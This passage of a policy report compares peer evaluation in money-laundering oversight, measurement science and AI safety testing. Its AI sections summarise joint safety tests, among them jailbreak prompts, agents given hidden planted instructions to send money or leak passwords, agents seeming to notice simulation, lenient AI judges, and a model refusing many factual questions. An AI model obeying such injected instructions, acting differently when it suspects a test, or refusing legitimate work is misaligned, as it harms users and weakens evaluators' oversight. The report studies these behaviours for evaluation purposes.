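FATF grey-listed Pakistan, for example, in June 2018 and took it off the list in October 2022, after the country had cracked down on people who financed terrorists and adopted many other reforms.

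Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), however, interpret their results in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* as evidence against the market explanation. Governments might also change their laws because listing embarrasses them, because aid donors react, or because they fear a market response that never comes. The cause matters to anyone who wants to copy FATF, because any group of reviewers can embarrass a government, but few can count on banks around the world to act on their findings.

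### Good laws with poor results

A FATF report on the previous round of evaluations found that countries were much better at passing laws than at using them. Weak points included investigating and prosecuting money laundering and revealing who really owns companies, according to JD Supra. On company ownership, 52% of countries had the necessary laws, but only 9% achieved satisfactory results.

This gap is partly to the assessors' credit, because they were willing to give other governments low grades. Reviewers who wanted only to please their colleagues would not have done so. But the gap also suggests that governments respond to evaluations by doing what is easiest. A parliament can copy a recommended law in a few weeks, while training investigators takes years. Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance that still carry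 economic costs.

FATF changed its method for the round of evaluations that began in 2024. Assessors now give each country a short list of specific actions, and the country has three years to complete them before tougher measures begin. Rounds will last six years, down from an average of ten, according to FATF (2022). FATF members adopted the first two reports, on Belgium and Malaysia, in October 2025. The earliest three-year deadlines therefore fall in 2028, so it is too soon to know whether the new method improves results.

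Even with faster and more specific follow-up, nobody can check an assessor's grades for results against the amount of money criminals launder in a country, because that amount is unknown. More prosecutions could mean better policing or more crime.

### Room to bargain over grades

Critics also suspect that governments negotiate their grades, and the procedure gives them many opportunities to do so. The country under review can comment on two drafts of the legal analysis, an outline of the early findings and two drafts of the full report. It then meets the assessors face to face to settle disagreements, and it can argue its case again before all the members.

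Some of this is necessary, because foreign assessors will misunderstand some laws. FATF also limits what a country can gain at the final stage, when members can change the assessors' text only by consensus. A country that wants a better grade must therefore persuade every member. The same rule makes an overly generous report hard to change, although two dissatisfied countries can still ask for a correction before publication.

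Bargaining over grades is more likely to succeed while the assessors are still drafting. FATF keeps the drafts and discussions confidential, so outsiders cannot count how many grades rose between the first draft and the last, or see whether the evidence justified the changes. FATF could publish the assessors' original grades beside the final ones to address the suspicion that countries bargain for higher grades.

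### Heavier costs for weaker countries

In February 2021, the grey list contained 19 countries and territories, among them Albania, Burkina Faso, Jamaica and Uganda. None was a member of FATF. This does not prove bias, because poorer countries may well have weaker controls. But Lagarda and Verastegui found that the fall in inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies, so the same warning tends to harm these countries more.

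FATF has changed its rules in response. A FATF member or high-income country that does badly enough now goes straight into the review for listing, with a minor exception for countries with very few banks. Other countries normally enter the review only if they have more than $10 billion in "broad money", roughly cash plus bank deposits. The least developed countries usually get two years to correct their faults instead of one. FATF (2022) presents this as a way to focus on the greatest risks to the financial system and support countries with little capacity. Wealth and EU membership do not guarantee that a country stays off the grey list, which in 2026 included Monaco, Kuwait and Bulgaria.

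### Russia after 2022

FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It considered the war a violation of its core principles, which include the security of the financial system. The suspension did not result from a mutual evaluation, and anyone who values FATF as a technical body could reasonably worry about this precedent, however strong the case against Russia.

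Ukraine has repeatedly asked FATF to blacklist Russia, but Russia was still not among the three countries on the black list in October 2026. FATF needs a consensus of its members to issue a public warning, so a large country with a few loyal partners has a good chance of avoiding one. Suspending Russia's membership stopped it from reviewing other countries but did not trigger the banking restrictions that make blacklisting so damaging.

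### Whether this is a circle of equals

FATF's members evaluate one another. In 2026 they adopted reports on Italy, Singapore, Canada, Türkiye and Austria, though the IMF led the Austrian assessment. Large economies cannot opt out, and officials from smaller members can grade them.

Most of the 200 jurisdictions in the network are not FATF members, however. Regional bodies evaluate them, but FATF's members decide which countries to list. Experts from non-member countries help to review listed countries and co-chair the groups that do so, but FATF describes the process as "FATF-led". FATF can also stop a regional body from publishing a report until the body has dealt with a serious fault in it. To a country outside FATF, FATF therefore looks more like a higher authority than a group of peers.

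Powerful members can also start a review. Any delegation may nominate a country on the basis of "direct and specific knowledge", without waiting for an evaluation. Pakistan's grey-listing in 2018 followed a request from the United States, and by 2023 it was the only listing to have begun this way.

Financial markets add to the inequality. A bank in New York can drop its customers in a small economy at little cost, but a bank in a small economy can hardly stop dealing in dollars. Even if FATF listed the United States, few banks could cut ties with American banks. The severity of the penalty therefore depends on both how badly a country controls money laundering and how much it needs foreign banks.

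Banks and investors give FATF's evaluations a force that nuclear reviews lack, but they do not provide an outside check on FATF's judgement, because they react to its list without repeating the evaluation. If the assessors are wrong about a country, banks and investors may still withdraw their money, and the withdrawal will look like proof that the system works.

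## How national measurement institutes compare their results

National measurement institutes keep their countries' standards for the kilogram, the volt and other units. Unlike FATF's assessors, they can test one another's work directly, because several institutes can weigh the same piece of metal and compare results.

The accreditation bodies described earlier depend on this work. A laboratory's scales are only as accurate as the weights used to calibrate them, and the chain of calibrations normally leads back to a national institute. If the institute's kilogram is wrong, even a careful laboratory's measurements will be wrong.

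### The 1999 arrangement

In October 1999, directors of these institutes began signing a mutual recognition arrangement drawn up by the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM). Institutes from 64 member states and 36 associated states and economies have joined, according to BIPM, the international bureau that coordinates the work. The arrangement (CIPM, *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates*, 2003) creates no legally binding obligations, and each institute remains solely responsible for its own measurements.

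The arrangement is based on *key comparisons*, in which institutes measure the same objects or samples. Expert committees choose comparisons that test the main techniques in each field. Regional groups run further comparisons for institutes that did not take part, and a few institutes join both rounds to link the results.

Each institute also publishes claims about its capabilities, for example that it can calibrate a customer's 1 kg weight to within 0.05 mg. Experts in the institute's own region review the claim, and then the other regions can review it. If they ask for changes, a single vote against the revised claim blocks it. Comparison results are the best evidence, but BIPM's *Calibration and measurement capabilities in the context of the CIPM MRA* (2024) also allows reviewers to rely on publications, peer visits and other signs of competence. Some claims therefore depend on colleagues'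 judgement instead of a measurement.

Regional groups must also review each institute's quality management at least every five years, as Yamazawa (2026) explains in *CIPM MRA Requirements (Quality Management Systems)*. Some institutes use an accreditation body's assessment for this purpose, so accreditation bodies and measurement institutes partly depend on each other.

Anyone can look up the claims and comparisons in an open database. In November 2026 it covered 262 participants and contained 26,448 claims, 1,290 key comparisons and 786 supplementary comparisons, according to BIPM's *Calibration and Measurement Capabilities*. The comparison reports are also public and give each institute's result by name.

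### Four institutes weigh one kilogram

Suppose four institutes weigh the same metal cylinder. Each reports how far the cylinder's mass is from 1 kg, in micrograms (µg, millionths of a gram), with a standard uncertainty. If an institute has judged its uncertainty well, its results should be within one standard uncertainty of the true value about 68% of the time, and within two about 95% of the time.

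| Institute | Result (µg from 1 kg) | Standard uncertainty | Deviation from reference value | Largest acceptable deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | 10 | −11 | 15 |
| B | +20 | 10 | −1 | 15 |
| C | 0 | 20 | −21 | 38 |
| D | +90 | 20 | +69 | 38 |

The reference value is usually a weighted mean, in which more precise results count for more. Each result *x* gets a weight of 1/*u*², where *u* is its standard uncertainty:

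reference value = (10/100 + 20/100 + 0/400 + 90/400) / (1/100 + 1/100 + 1/400 + 1/400) = 0.525 / 0.025 = 21 µg.

The standard uncertainty of the reference value is 1/√0.025, or 6.3 µg.

D's deviation is 90 − 21 = 69 µg. The uncertainty of that deviation is √(20² − 6.3²), or about 19 µg. The formula has a minus sign because D's own result is part of the reference value, which makes the two more alike. Doubling the uncertainty gives a limit of 38 µg, so D's result is inconsistent with the reference value. A sound institute will exceed its limit about one time in twenty by chance.

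A chi-squared test checks the four results as a group. It divides each deviation by the institute's standard uncertainty, squares the answers and adds them up: 1.2 + 0.0 + 1.1 + 11.9 = 14.2. For four results with correct uncertainties, the sum should exceed 7.8 only 5% of the time. At least one institute has probably made a mistake or understated its uncertainty.

The institute in error is not necessarily D, since the other three may have made the same mistake. CIPM describes the reference value as a "close, but not necessarily the best, approximation" and accepts that a single participant may be nearer the truth.

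Suppose that a flaw common to all four institutes adds 50 µg to every result. The reference value also rises by 50 µg, so every deviation stays the same and neither test detects the flaw. A comparison can reveal disagreement among the participants, but not an error they all share, when their own results determine the reference value.

Overconfidence can also distort the reference value. If D had claimed an uncertainty of 5 µg instead of 20 µg, its result would have raised the reference value to 62 µg. All four institutes, including D, would then have exceeded their limits, and the test would not have shown which one was at fault.

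### After an inconsistent result

One institute, called the pilot, collects the results. If a result looks odd, the pilot asks the institute concerned to check its arithmetic, but does not tell it the size or direction of the discrepancy. This rule, from BIPM's *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021), makes it hard for an institute to adjust its result towards the others.

If the institute finds no numerical error, it can withdraw the result only for a reason unrelated to its own performance, such as damage to the object in transit. It can also request a new comparison with one other institute, but this counts as a separate comparison.

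An institute whose result contradicts its published claims can increase its stated uncertainty, fix the cause within six months, or withdraw the claims temporarily or permanently. The regional group has 90 days to present a plan. If the plan has not solved the problem within six months of the problem being discovered, the group must ask for the claims to be hidden from the public database. They can stay hidden for up to five years, after which the institute loses them.

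This penalty affects only the measurements in doubt. An institute that has trouble measuring mass can still sell thermometer calibrations, so its colleagues have less reason to hesitate than voters deciding whether to suspend a whole accreditation body. Yamazawa notes that claims are often hidden because the regional group's approval of an institute's quality management has lapsed. Many hidden claims therefore have nothing to do with bad measurements.

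### The kilogram comparison of 2024

*Realization of the kilogram* (Stock, Conceição et al., 2026) describes a comparison among ten institutes, including BIPM. Each institute determined the mass of one or two of its own weights, and BIPM then compared the weights with each other. The results were consistent overall, with a chi-squared value of 5.5, well below the limit of 16.9. Canada's result deviated from the reference value by 20.2 µg, just over its limit of 19.8 µg, but with ten results there is roughly a 40% chance that at least one will exceed its limit by luck.

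China sent two weights, whose results differed by 195 µg. The Chinese institute found no error, and nobody could establish the cause. The organisers and the institute agreed to exclude one weight, on the hypothesis that its mass had changed after the institute measured it. A lenient group could use such agreements to hide bad results, but the published report includes the excluded result, so readers can judge the decision.

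In 2021, the results from Germany's and Canada's institutes differed by 50 µg, almost three times the combined uncertainty. The comparison revealed the disagreement, but the German institute had to examine its own equipment to find the error. Before the 2024 comparison, it discovered that it had been underestimating the surface layers on the silicon spheres it uses to determine mass. The correction added about 14 µg, and a similar error had affected its 2019 and 2021 results. In 2024, the gap between the two institutes was 28 µg.

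A participant from Taiwan could have shared such an error, because it took most of the properties of its silicon sphere from the German institute and used reference samples calibrated there. Its result did not count towards the reference value, but only because Taiwan is an associate, not a full member.

### Constants that agreed and were wrong

In 1915, Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured the electron's g-factor, a magnetic property, as 1.02 ± 0.10. The correct value is roughly 2, so their error was almost ten times their stated uncertainty. Around the same time, the American physicist Barnett obtained 2.0 and 2.3. After hearing of Einstein and de Haas's result, Barnett repeated the experiments and reported a value between 1.1 and 1.4. Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* gives this as one of several cases in which physicists found what they expected.

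Henrion and Fischhoff found a similar pattern in measurements of the speed of light. Twice, the results clustered around one value for years and then jumped to another, often many times the stated uncertainty away. They also found that experimenters had understated their uncertainties for all but one of the other constants they examined. The exception was a ratio of two versions of the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance. Experimenters knew that this ratio should be one, and the probability of their results being so close to one by chance was 1 in 200.

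Richard Feynman described how this can happen without fraud. Robert Millikan's early value for the electron's charge was slightly too low, and later values rose gradually instead of going straight to the right one. Feynman's explanation, quoted in *Generalized Universal Inference on Risk Minimizers* (2024), was that physicists searched for errors when their results were far above Millikan's and "didn't look so hard" when they were close. Even so, estimates after 1931 were mostly close to the true value.

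Key comparisons reduce this danger because institutes submit their results before they see the others'. In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2017) analysed 3,712 measurements from such comparisons. About 23% of pairs differed by more than two combined standard uncertainties, although fewer than 5% should have. About 6% differed by more than five, which should almost never happen. So even the best national laboratories often overestimate their own accuracy. But because the institutes submitted their results blind, the comparisons at least revealed these disagreements.

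Scientists do not always know how to handle such disagreements. Measurements of the strength of gravity, for example, are inconsistent with one another. One remedy, which *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant* (2019) traces to the physicist Raymond Birge, is to multiply all the stated uncertainties by the same factor until the results are compatible. This acknowledges the problem but leaves the weighted mean unchanged, and the larger uncertainty may still not cover an error that all the experiments share.

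### Different methods and fixed constants

Institutes can guard against shared error by measuring the same thing in different ways. Six institutes in the kilogram comparison used Kibble balances, which balance a weight against an electromagnetic force, and China used a related device. The other three used silicon spheres, whose mass they calculated from the size of the sphere and the spacing of its atoms. An error in measuring voltage would affect a Kibble balance but not the measured size of a sphere. Agreement between the methods is therefore better evidence that the results are correct than agreement among ten balances of the same design would be.

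Physicists have long checked their results by comparing different kinds of measurement. *The physicists philosophy of physics* (2024) describes how Birge did this for the speed of light in 1929, using three kinds of measurement. But Bailey points out that nobody can change all the equipment, methods, theory and people between two measurements, so some shared error may always remain.

A change to the definition of the kilogram removed another source of shared error. Until 20 May 2019, a kilogram was the mass of one metal cylinder kept near Paris. If the cylinder had lost some material, the unit would have changed, and institutes that traced their weights to it would still have agreed with each other. The kilogram is now defined by a fixed value of the Planck constant, a constant of nature, so any institute with the right equipment can produce one without access to the cylinder.

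The equipment is still imperfect, even with the constant fixed. In 2017, the eight measurements used to choose the constant's value disagreed by more than their uncertainties allowed. Institutes therefore still calibrate customers' weights against an agreed "consensus value". CCM's *Calculation of the Consensus Value for the Kilogram 2026* (2026), from the expert committee for mass, explains how it set the latest one. The average of the last three comparisons put the mass of the old cylinder at 15 µg below 1 kg. The previous consensus value was 7 µg below, and the committee normally limits any change to 5 µg, so it chose 12 µg below. It knowingly put stability ahead of its best current average, though the 3 µg difference is small compared with the uncertainty of 20 µg.

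### Samples with a known answer

Proficiency testing can expose an error that every participant shares. An organiser sends samples to many laboratories, which report their results without knowing the right answer. Suppose the organiser adds lead to a batch of paint until each kilogram contains 80 mg, and considers a typical error of 5 mg acceptable. A common score is the laboratory's error divided by this acceptable error, so a laboratory that reports 97 mg scores (97 − 80)/5 = 3.4. Organisers often treat a score above 2 as a warning and 3 or more as a failure. If all the laboratories used the same faulty method and reported 97 mg, they would all fail.

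Institutes would probably not find this fault by reading each other's files. The files might show that a trained chemist followed the procedure exactly, using a recently serviced instrument. A reviewer who had learned the same procedure would have no reason to object. Comparing the result with a known answer would show that it is wrong, even if nobody yet understands why.

The test loses this advantage if the organiser uses the average of the participants' results as the correct answer, because it then has the same weakness as a key comparison. A laboratory may also recognise a test sample and give it to its best chemist, or ask another laboratory what it found. Organisers can respond by disguising samples as ordinary customers' orders and varying the amount of lead.

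The organiser can make mistakes too. Accreditation now covers organisers of proficiency tests, according to BIPM, so accreditation bodies help check the tests used in checking laboratories. But someone who doubts the lead content can weigh out the ingredients again without trusting any of these bodies.

### What comparisons and known answers can test

Several bodies can compare their results only if they can all examine the same thing and it changes little between examinations. Metal weights, divided blood samples and copies of a computer file can meet these conditions. AI safety institutes have begun comparing their tests of the same AI models. A proficiency test also needs an answer that the organiser can establish independently and keep secret.

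Much of what regulators do fails one of these conditions. Two nuclear regulators cannot each supervise the same power plant for ten years to see which one prevents more accidents. FATF's assessors have no true figure for money laundering to compare their grades with. Some answers, such as the height of the next large tsunami, will eventually be known but may come too late to help.

Organisers can still test parts of such work. They could give audit offices invented accounts containing a hidden fraud, or ask nuclear regulators to review a safety analysis with a deliberate mistake. Journalists did much the same when they submitted a dangerous artificial hip to European certifiers. These exercises can show whether staff recognise a fault put in front of them, but they are a poor test of whether staff would have thought to look for it or would confront a powerful company about it.

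## Joint testing by the network of AI safety institutes

AI safety institutes can compare their work more easily than most regulators can. Several of them can run the same test on copies of the same AI model, much as measurement institutes weigh the same piece of metal. Members of an international network of these institutes published three such joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025.

### Ten members with different powers

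The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are public bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became its coordinator at the same time, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network had the same ten members when it met in Seoul in July 2026 (UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026)).

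The new name drops the word "safety", and the members do not all want the same things from the network. The American member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. NIST says in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence".

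The network publishes tests and advice but is not a regulator. It warned readers not to treat the results of its second exercise as a sign that any model was unsafe or fit for release. Each member's powers at home depend on its government. CAISI writes guidelines and helps industry develop voluntary standards. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework the White House finalised in August 2026 for testing models' hacking abilities is also voluntary. The EU's member, the AI Office, is in a stronger position because it belongs to the European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act.

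The British institute tests the most advanced models, but it needs the developers' cooperation, and most of the leading developers are American. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US officials had reviewed them. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026). The US government dropped its request a few weeks later, according to a *Telegraph* report summarised in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). One member's government was therefore able to interrupt another member's work without commenting on its quality.

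### Three institutes test one model

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot exercise in October and November 2024. They tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download, on public sets of questions with known answers. They used two software platforms, Inspect and Moonshot. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives each institute's scores on two of the tests:

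| Institute | School mathematics (% correct) | Reading comprehension (score out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The first mathematics scores differed by more than six points, although all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and told it to reason step by step. Singapore and the US had used the same eight examples. The institutes shared their code and read through the model's answers together. They traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and in how much they let the model write. An institute can therefore underrate a model if its own software misreads an answer or cuts it off.

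The exercise worked like a key comparison, but with weaker protection against bias, because the institutes could see all the scores while they searched together for the error. They found specific faults in the code, so the correction was probably right, though the comparison could not have revealed an error they all made. The British and American scores still differ by about twice their combined uncertainty, so a smaller difference in method may remain.

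The institutes' reading comprehension scores differed because they chose to prompt the model differently. The US institute gave it detailed instructions, which it had spent time improving, and told it to reason step by step. The British and Singaporean institutes gave only basic instructions, though Singapore added four examples. The US score was 9.4 points higher than the British score, a gap almost 19 times their combined uncertainty, so the stated uncertainties evidently did not cover the effect of the instructions.

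The organisers knew the correct answer to each question, but nobody could tell which reading score was right, because a model's score depends on how hard the tester tries to bring out its best performance. A law that applied only to models scoring at least 80 would have covered this model in the US and exempted it in Britain and Singapore. When testing for a dangerous ability, such as hacking, a tester who gives poor instructions could wrongly conclude that a model is harmless.

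The US institute ran a third test alone, trying the model in 14 languages. The model did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But all the worked examples were in English, and the members concluded that native speakers could help them design a fairer test.

### Safeguards in ten languages

The second exercise, published in February 2025, examined whether models' safeguards hold up outside English. Singapore and Japan led it. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts. Some were requests for help with crimes, breaches of privacy or copyright violations, and others were "jailbreaks", which try to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Singapore tested the prompts on two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages. Another AI model judged whether each response was acceptable, and then people at the institutes did the same.

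*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human judges accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's. It does not say which model received which score. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and they were weakest against jailbreaks.

The AI judge disagreed with the human judges on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. In one case, a user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what such a test would need and advised consulting a lawyer. The AI judge accepted the response because it included a warning, but the human judge rejected it because the tone and detail seemed to encourage the test.

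Human judgements cannot be treated as known correct answers. Some of the judges changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, and most languages had few judges. Differences in national law also affected the results. Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, judged the responses from the point of view of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Testers from a single country might not have noticed that the prompt was based on their own country's law.

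Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin with the same settings but slightly different computing environments. These repeat tests were the closest equivalent to the pilot's comparison, but the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' summary, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), does not report how much their results differed from Singapore's.

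The UK led a separate part on hacking. It ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking tasks, and on 13,000 prompts from a test that France had developed. It made ten attempts at each, and used a Korean translation of Cybench as well as the English original. The members had agreed in advance how to prompt the model, so they did not have to reconcile different results afterwards.

But that agreement also had a drawback. The pilot exposed faults because three institutes had made their own choices. When one institute runs every test on its own platform and writes the scoring guide, a flaw in either can affect all the results in the same way. The human judges could catch some bad verdicts by the AI judge, but they worked with responses that Singapore had collected.

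### Agents that leak, defraud and hack

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. All members except the US took part, nine in total. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

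Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but contained a trap. For example, a file the agent had to read might contain a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger, or one of several tweets it had to post might include a password. All the tools were simulated, so neither agent could do real damage.

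The larger agent passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. An agent could fail by behaving dangerously, but also by refusing a harmless task or being unable to operate the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in technical failures of this last kind. Some technical failures were due to faulty tools or translations. In at least seven English cases, an agent seemed to realise that it was in a simulation, which makes its behaviour a poorer guide to what it would do outside one.

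This exercise used two AI judges, and they did worse than the single judge in the second exercise. One disagreed with the human judges on 15% to 36% of the responses, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. When they disagreed, both AI judges were usually too lenient. For example, they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. To keep the human judges from copying such mistakes, Singapore moved the AI verdicts off their main scoring sheet, as members had asked after the second exercise.

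Two other members varied the test. South Korea found that changing the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's output is, made no significant difference to safety. Larger models generally passed more often than smaller ones. France tried a different model and rewrote the AI judge's instructions. The original instructions had told the judge to work out the type of task, which the testers already knew.

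The hacking part came closer to a division of labour. The UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two unnamed open models on Cybench and on 79 tasks from another test, Intercode. They first ran the same baseline test to make sure their set-ups matched, and then each varied different settings.

Most settings made little difference. A higher temperature lowered one model's success rate, but removing a tool or changing the instructions had no significant effect. One model reached its text limit in 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, yet doubling the limit hardly helped. Luck mattered more than the settings. On Intercode, each model had mixed results on about half the tasks, solving them in some of its ten attempts and failing in others, so an institute that tried each task only once could get a misleading result.

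The main statistical analysis estimated the effects of the settings, tests and models, but not of the institute that ran the test. If one institute's set-up had a hidden fault, the analysis could have attributed its effect to the setting that the institute was varying. The baseline runs reduced this risk, but they could not reveal a fault that all three set-ups shared.

### Who runs the models

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) reviewed the reports on all three exercises to find out what each member had done. They found no further exercises as of October 2026.

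| Member | Exercises it led or co-led | Exercises in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, United Kingdom | 3 | 3 |
| Japan, United States | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 |
| France, South Korea, EU AI Office | 0 | 1 |
| Canada, Kenya | 0 | 0 |

The reports may leave out some of the smaller members' work, but they show a clear difference in members' roles. For the third exercise, for example, Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing, but Singapore ran them and wrote the scoring guide. A member that never runs a model can question the lead institute's results but cannot reproduce them. Money does not fully explain the difference, since Canada is a rich country.

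In the third exercise, the AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues point out that the people best placed to notice such errors had the least control over the scoring tools. Kenya provided the Kiswahili speakers, and India, where most Hindi and Telugu speakers live, is not a member of the network.

Members also work together in smaller groups. Singapore and South Korea followed up the third exercise with a test of whether agents leak data during 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee's accounts. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes the test as a way for the two institutes to share expertise.

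### Agreed practice in 2026

In February 2026 the network published eight points of agreement and five open questions. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agreed, among other things, that evaluators should state their purpose in advance, report how uncertain their results are, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. The network's earlier report on its third exercise did not meet that last standard, because it does not name the models tested and outsiders therefore cannot repeat the tests.

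The open questions included what evaluators should keep secret and how they should test a whole product instead of the model inside it. Several members have since published their own answers. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, except about details that could help someone misuse a model or cheat on a test. France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to start with quick tests and to ask whether any result would change a decision.

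The network (NAAIMES) published its first guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026), in July to address the problems that the pilot had exposed. It recommends that evaluators always score different models' answers in the same way, but allows them to adapt the prompts to each model if they want to know the most it can do. It also recommends checking an automated judge against human judgements on a representative sample.

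The guidance covers only automated tests that already exist. It does not cover how to design new tests or interpret results. It also excludes agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and tests of how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. It was reasonable for the members to agree on the easier part first, but a government deciding whether a powerful model is dangerous would depend heavily on the missing parts. The members plan to work on agents next.

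### Testing together without evaluating each other

The institutes test models together and compare methods, but this is not peer evaluation. None of the roles that Adan and colleagues recorded involved evaluating another institute, and the network's 2026 announcements mention no such evaluation. Members may have reviewed one another in private, but outsiders could not judge the result.

A few parts of the exercises came close to mutual review. In the pilot, the three institutes reviewed one another's code. In the third exercise, Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's judgements of the English responses. Each time, members examined one piece of work, and its makers knew that others would see it. They did not check whether the institute had enough skilled staff, whether its government or a developer could suppress a finding, or whether it had missed something in a test it ran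 alone.

Tests before release are the most important example. All the models the network has named were already available to the public, so the exercises show little about how well an institute examines an unreleased model under time pressure, with whatever access the developer allows. If the British institute tells ministers that such a model is safe, no other member has to repeat the test.

This will matter more if members begin to rely on each other's results. When the network began, the European Commission said it should eventually reach "complementary testing" among its members. If that means dividing up the tests, Japan, for example, might accept a British result without repeating the work. Japan would then need a reason to trust the British institute, just as Finnish officials need a reason to trust Portugal's accreditation body.

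### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other

The developers Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than the institutes in one respect, by testing each other's work. In the summer of 2025, each ran its internal safety tests on the other's released models, and both published their findings that August. Each gave the other access through its API, the connection that paying customers use, and relaxed some outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

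Anthropic found that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more willing than its own Claude models to help with simulated misuse, such as planning an attack. But it judged another OpenAI model, o3, to behave as well as Claude or better overall. OpenAI found that Claude was good at protecting its developer's instructions from users who tried to override them, but did worse than o3 against jailbreaks. In a test of factual accuracy, Claude declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, so it invented few answers but was often unhelpful.

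Both companies therefore published criticism and some praise of a competitor. This fits Hilary and Lennox's finding that accounting firms reviewed their competitors more strictly than other firms. But the arrangement was a direct swap, in which each company knew the other was about to publish a report on it.

The exercise could not show that either company's models were safe. Each company had developed its tests mainly on its own models, so a low score could partly reflect an unfamiliar test. The two companies also train their models in similar ways and may overlook the same dangers. They tested each other's finished models but did not examine how the other company decides whether a model is ready for release.

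OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a formal agreement in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. According to a summary of the report by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), the proposed contract would have been legally binding and would have let each company look for flaws in the other's models. Neither company would have kept the other's data. The contract would have covered only models already on sale, so any warning would have come after release.

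## What mutual evaluation of AI safety institutes would require

A government that relied on a foreign institute's verdict on an AI model would need to know whether that institute was competent and free to report what it found. Joint tests of a model reveal only part of this. No published plan appears to explain how AI safety institutes would evaluate one another, but several proposals include parts of such a plan.

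### Certifying countries instead of companies

The most ambitious proposal, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), predates the institutes. It called for an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. The organization would set minimum standards and check whether each country had put them into law and could enforce them. It would probably also judge results, as FATF does for money laundering. In one version, countries would have to license the largest models, the companies that train them and large data centres.

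A country that failed would lose trade. Participating countries would ban imports of products containing AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell them advanced chips. Aviation already works similarly. A United Nations agency audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and the United States can ban airlines from countries that fall short.

Governments often fail to punish one another because each hopes that another will do it. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest requiring countries to write the trade bans into their own law to be certified. The bans would then apply unless governments agreed to waive them.

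They also raise objections to their own plan. Powerful countries have conflicting interests in AI, and some might use inspections to learn a rival's secrets. To reduce this risk, national regulators would normally be the ones to deal with companies. Other countries might also leave the system if an important market did.

This organisation would have authority over the countries it certified, but those countries would help to govern it. Trager and colleagues suggest that countries with the most advanced AI industries could have more say, because they might not join otherwise. These countries would then have the most influence over the standards, although they also have the most to lose from strict ones.

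### Recognising tests and auditing the auditors

Later proposals would require less of governments. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Looking ahead* (2025) proposes that the EU AI Office and the British institute align their methods for measuring risk so that each could recognise the other's measurements. They would still keep some sensitive findings to themselves.

Developers have a commercial reason to support this. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), they will not want to arrange access separately for each institute or wait through repeated rounds of tests that produce the same evidence. The paper suggests that institutes might specialise. But if only one institute tested for a particular danger, there would be no second result to compare with its findings.

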